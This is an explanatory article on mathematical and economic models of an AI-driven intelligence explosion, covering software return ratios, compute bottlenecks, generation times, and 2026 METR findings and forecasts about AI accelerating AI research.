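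Spending also responds to progress, unlike in Solomonoff's and Kurzweil's models. As AI takes over more tasks, it generates more revenue, so companies put a larger share of output into chips, training and research.

Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can do all of them. His central estimate was about three years. He guessed that full automation would need roughly 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20 percent level, so effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year on average to cover the gap in three years. Nobody had measured that gap, and his estimate of takeoff length depended on it.

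### The software return ratio

Chip factories take years to build, but software can be changed in an afternoon, so later researchers asked whether improvements in software alone could cause an intelligence explosion while the number of chips stayed fixed. In a 2025 Forethought paper, Daniel Eth and Davidson assumed that AI already does all AI research. The outcome then depends on the software return ratio, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

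Suppose r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, is 2. After one doubling of cumulative research, the same chips supply four times as much research labour. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but with four times the labour it takes half as long. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes about 41 percent longer. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1.

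Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold and notes that the derivation assumes a constant stock of chips. This assumption matters most when r is slightly below 1. If the stock of chips grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast. With r = 0.83 and chips growing by 10 percent a year, efficiency would eventually grow by 59 percent a year. That is not an explosion by the usual definition, though the difference might matter little in practice.

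Researchers estimate r by counting past doublings. If a program's efficiency doubled six times while research input doubled four times, r was 1.5. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects the published figures and adds a new one. The published figures include Eth and Davidson's range, an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

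| Software | Central r | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several fields | not given | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

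Four of the six ranges include values above and below 1. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experts disagree because all the work so far has relied on flawed data and models.

The inputs to Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 are rough. The figure is the growth of efficiency, 0.92 a year at a continuous rate, divided by the growth of research labour, 0.86 a year. The efficiency estimate is based mainly on the falling price of using openly available models to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The labour estimate comes from staff numbers at AI companies. Other estimates of efficiency growth differ from one another by up to a factor of ten.

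### From r to a date

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the growth exponent 1 + λ − β, written p here. Eth and Davidson's r is λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1, but away from 1 their values can differ.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. The software return ratio is then 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the growth exponent is 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. If efficiency is growing at 0.347 a year when machines take over the research, it becomes infinite after

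1 / (0.347 × 0.1) ≈ 29 years

Anyone who mistook the 1.2 for a growth exponent would get 14 years.

A return ratio of 1.2 doesn't determine the date by itself. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, the wait is 17 years, and with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, it is 58. The ratio can be estimated from past data on research and efficiency, but finding λ separately would require knowing how much progress is lost when many researchers work at once. The date depends just as much on the starting pace. At Tadepalli's 0.92 a year, the 29-year wait falls to 11 years.

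### Researchers or experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses chips. If ideas are useless without tests, a million extra machine researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little. Eth and Davidson's threshold applies only if research labour can substitute for computing power. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace the compute available for experiments.

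In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out the conditions for a software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts, so that share multiplied by λ must be larger than β. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu considered fairly implausible.

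They estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money uses more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. If a 1 percent change in relative prices changes the ratio of compute to researchers by 2 percent, σ is 2.

When compute was measured in ordinary units, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. When it was measured in experiments near the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

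The two versions give different results because computing got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. Suppose, for example, that a unit of computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company's spending on research compute rises tenfold relative to its wage bill, and the largest models need 1,000 times as much computing to train.

| | Measured in compute | Measured in large experiments |
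|---|---|---|
| Price relative to wages | falls tenfold | rises 100-fold |
| Amount per researcher | rises 100-fold | falls tenfold |
| Implied σ | 2 | 0.5 |

The company's spending is the same in both columns. If it was buying compute, it bought much more as the price fell, which suggests compute can replace people. If it was buying large experiments, it spent more on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests it could not do without them.

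The choice therefore depends on whether researchers need experiments near full size. Whitfill and Wu saw a case for each version. The data on ordinary compute are better, but adding the size of the largest models to the regression changed the answer, which should not have happened if ordinary compute were the right measure. Researchers also learn from small experiments. If machines became better than people at predicting large results from small ones, researchers could run more useful experiments on the same chips.

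The data are too limited to settle the question. They consist of 27 yearly observations, some with wages taken from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They warned that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

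Even if σ is below 1, the ceiling may be very high. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, and labour then becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Largest possible rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.61 | 3-fold |
| 0.8 | 16-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A bottleneck at 0.5 would rule out anything most people would call an explosion. A bottleneck at 0.9 would eventually stop an explosion, but only after research effort had risen several hundredfold.

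The dispute also affects estimates of r. Tadepalli's calculation counts research labour as the only input, but computing power has also been growing. Suppose experiments and labour contribute equally, σ is 1, and compute for experiments quadruples every year. Research input then grows at 1.12 a year instead of 0.86, which cuts r to 0.82. Machine researchers supply only the labour half of the input, so the number to compare with 1 is half of r, or 0.41. This is far below the threshold for an explosion, while the original estimate was close to it.

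### Better researchers and more of them

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform.

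An intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total supply of machine labour doesn't grow.

The ceiling on research can stay ahead of the rising difficulty of new ideas even if AI never takes over the last task. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling nearly sixfold, so AI progress only has to keep shrinking that share fast enough. This model differs from an economy in which machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks each year, because here faster progress also speeds up automation.

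Tadepalli measured capability using time horizons from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task. Tadepalli estimated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and that METR's 96 tasks resemble real AI research.

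Capability easily passed its threshold, with a return of 3.45 against the required 1, while efficiency barely passed at 1.07. Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49 percent of the draws led to an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges cover only what has been published. The model also leaves out the experiments bottleneck, so its result applies only if Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version is wrong.

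The uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs comes mainly from the rate of efficiency progress. Learning the true rate would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while learning all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. No explosions occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but they occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### Investment, research taste and other industries

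Tadepalli took the figure of 0.61 from GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025. GATE models AI development as part of a whole economy. Its planner decides each year how much output people consume and how much goes into chips, AI research and ordinary capital, so investment rises when expected returns from AI are high. Investing very quickly costs extra in GATE, which keeps the economy from turning all its output into data centres at once.

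The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built a model that represents the research loop more directly. AI first automates coding and then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With better taste, the same number of experiments produces more progress. The model needs an estimate of how quickly taste improves, but taste is hard to measure. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that a METR researcher published a simplified version, which forecasts when AI research will be almost fully automated.

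In a 2026 paper on networks of innovation, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek modeled a broader feedback loop. As Tadepalli describes it, the loop runs through the whole economy, with AI as one sector, and progress in one sector spills over into others.

Suppose machine researchers improve both software and chips, and research labour is proportional to the quality of each. Combining the two versions of Jones's equation shows that growth reaches infinity if the two return ratios add up to more than 1. Software with a ratio of 0.83 falls short alone, but a ratio of 0.2 for chips would bring the total above 1. The historical figures for chip density imply a ratio of about 5. Including chips therefore makes an explosion much easier in these equations, which leave out the time needed to manufacture better chips.

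### How long each loop takes

Ord's August 2026 paper focuses on the delay between finding an improvement and using it to speed up research. A continuous equation has no such delay. In practice, a developer has to design, train and test a model before using it to work on the next one. The length of this loop is its generation time, like the time between generations of neutrons in Fermi's pile.

Take the equation with a growth exponent of 2 and turn it into steps, so that each loop adds the square of present ability:

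A_(n+1) = A_n + A_n²

Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and then about 10^13. If each loop takes six months, this takes three years. Growth is far faster than exponential, but ability is still finite after any finite number of loops. Ability could become infinite by a given date only if infinitely many loops finished before then, which is impossible if every loop takes at least some minimum time.

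A singularity therefore requires loops that shrink fast enough for their lengths to add up to a finite total. Loops of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on shrink fast enough, but loops of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers infinitely many shorter and shorter stretches. The borderline cases involve the same chain of logarithms that Moravec found.

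Ability must also grow without limit over an endless series of loops, though the growth can be very slow. Ord proves that these two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, and that satisfying one by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other.

Two of his examples give odd results. In one, the nth loop takes 1/n time units and multiplies ability, A, by 2^A. There is no singularity, yet ability starting from 1 passes 10^600 in just over two time units. In the other, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 time units and adds only 1/n to ability. Ability then reaches infinity after about 100 time units, but with one unit to go it is only about 460.

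The halving series meets both conditions. If rounds instead have a minimum length, the machines follow the original series until a round reaches that minimum, and then their speed doubles at regular intervals.

| Shortest possible round | Speed when the floor takes over | Speed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 times human | 16 times human |
| Three months | 16 | 512 |
| One month | 32 | 262,000 |
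| One week | 128 | 10^18 |
| No floor | never | infinite after four years |

Any minimum time removes the infinity, but a minimum of one week barely slows the machines in practice, so the length of the minimum matters far more to a forecast than whether one exists.

Growth becomes exponential here only because each round doubles speed. If the gain per round also increased, growth would stay faster than exponential even if rounds had a minimum length. In the continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't become infinite in finite time occurs only in a very narrow range. In Ord's model, it is the normal result when gains increase and rounds have a minimum length.

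Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines might take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the program that organises its work in seconds, but Ord expects these rewrites to stop producing improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He describes a plausible course in which growth is exponential at human speed, accelerates as machines shorten the generation time, becomes a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally levels off.

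Monthly growth of 10 percent, then 20, then 30, looks like the start of a singularity, but a growth rate that rises by a fixed amount each month never leads to one. Measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because later returns may differ. Ord suggests that AI companies might have to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. He also stresses that a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, which could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve did not change.

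Ord calls the work of Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil a "little-known earlier literature by computer scientists". He credits it with allowing a wider choice of formulas than recent models, most of which use powers of A.

### What AI added to AI research in 2026

By late 2026, outside researchers had begun to observe the loop directly. METR staff spent three months inside Anthropic and reported their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that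 would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In the toy equations, a twofold speed-up would come late. Once that happens in Moravec's model of people and computers working together, the model reaches infinity after only one more ordinary doubling time. At Tadepalli's rate of efficiency growth, that doubling time is nine months.

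Moravec's model has no diminishing returns, and adding them changes the result greatly. The next table starts from the same point, with machines and people contributing equally and people alone improving efficiency at 0.92 a year. It keeps λ at 1, holds the number of chips fixed and leaves out the experiments bottleneck.

| Software return ratio r | Years to a further thousandfold gain in efficiency |
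|---|---|
| No diminishing returns | 0.75 |
| 2.52 (top of Tadepalli's range) | 1.3 |
| 1.07 (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 5.3 |
| 0.83 (chess) | 16 |
| 0.45 (bottom of Tadepalli's range) | 4,100 |

A measured doubling in the speed of research is compatible with every row of the table. METR's comparison also used a general index of AI ability, not software efficiency, and AI companies were adding chips throughout the period.

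Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly took the findings as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. More capable models had clearly added a lot of research labour. Progress had also become easier than he expected, partly because of gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

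Davidson changed his mind only slightly about experiments. Research had already roughly doubled in speed without running short of compute, which in his view ruled out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. If σ is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal shares, for example, extra labour can at most double research effort. But compute was not fixed at the time, so this was an easier test than a software-only explosion would have to pass. Davidson also thought that the most plausible bottlenecks would appear later, and that some algorithms might be discoverable only by training larger models.

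METR published broader test results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported that the abilities AI research depends on were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that METR had included much longer tasks than before, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. If time horizons doubled twice as fast as Tadepalli assumed, the capability return would rise from 3.45 to 6.9, but the chance of an explosion would hardly change, because capability was already well above its threshold. Ord adds that a time horizon could become infinite without the system matching people in general, because an infinite horizon would mean only that the system was perfectly reliable at the kinds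 of task in the test.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. The choice of a research direction, which is the main part of what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, cannot be checked so quickly. If this weakness lasts, people will remain the bottleneck in deciding which experiments to run.

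The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected automated research to then pack so much progress into one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away, but changed his mind after seeing AI advance in fields where answers are easy to check. His evidence included METR's finding that research had sped up.

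Some readers objected, including one who used AI daily at work and saw nothing like what Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that he had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He still rejected the idea that current models could automate all office work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs.

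Erdil, who worked on both GATE and the chess estimate of r, was more doubtful. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that either figure called for serious preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they are consistent with either a long wait or an early explosion.
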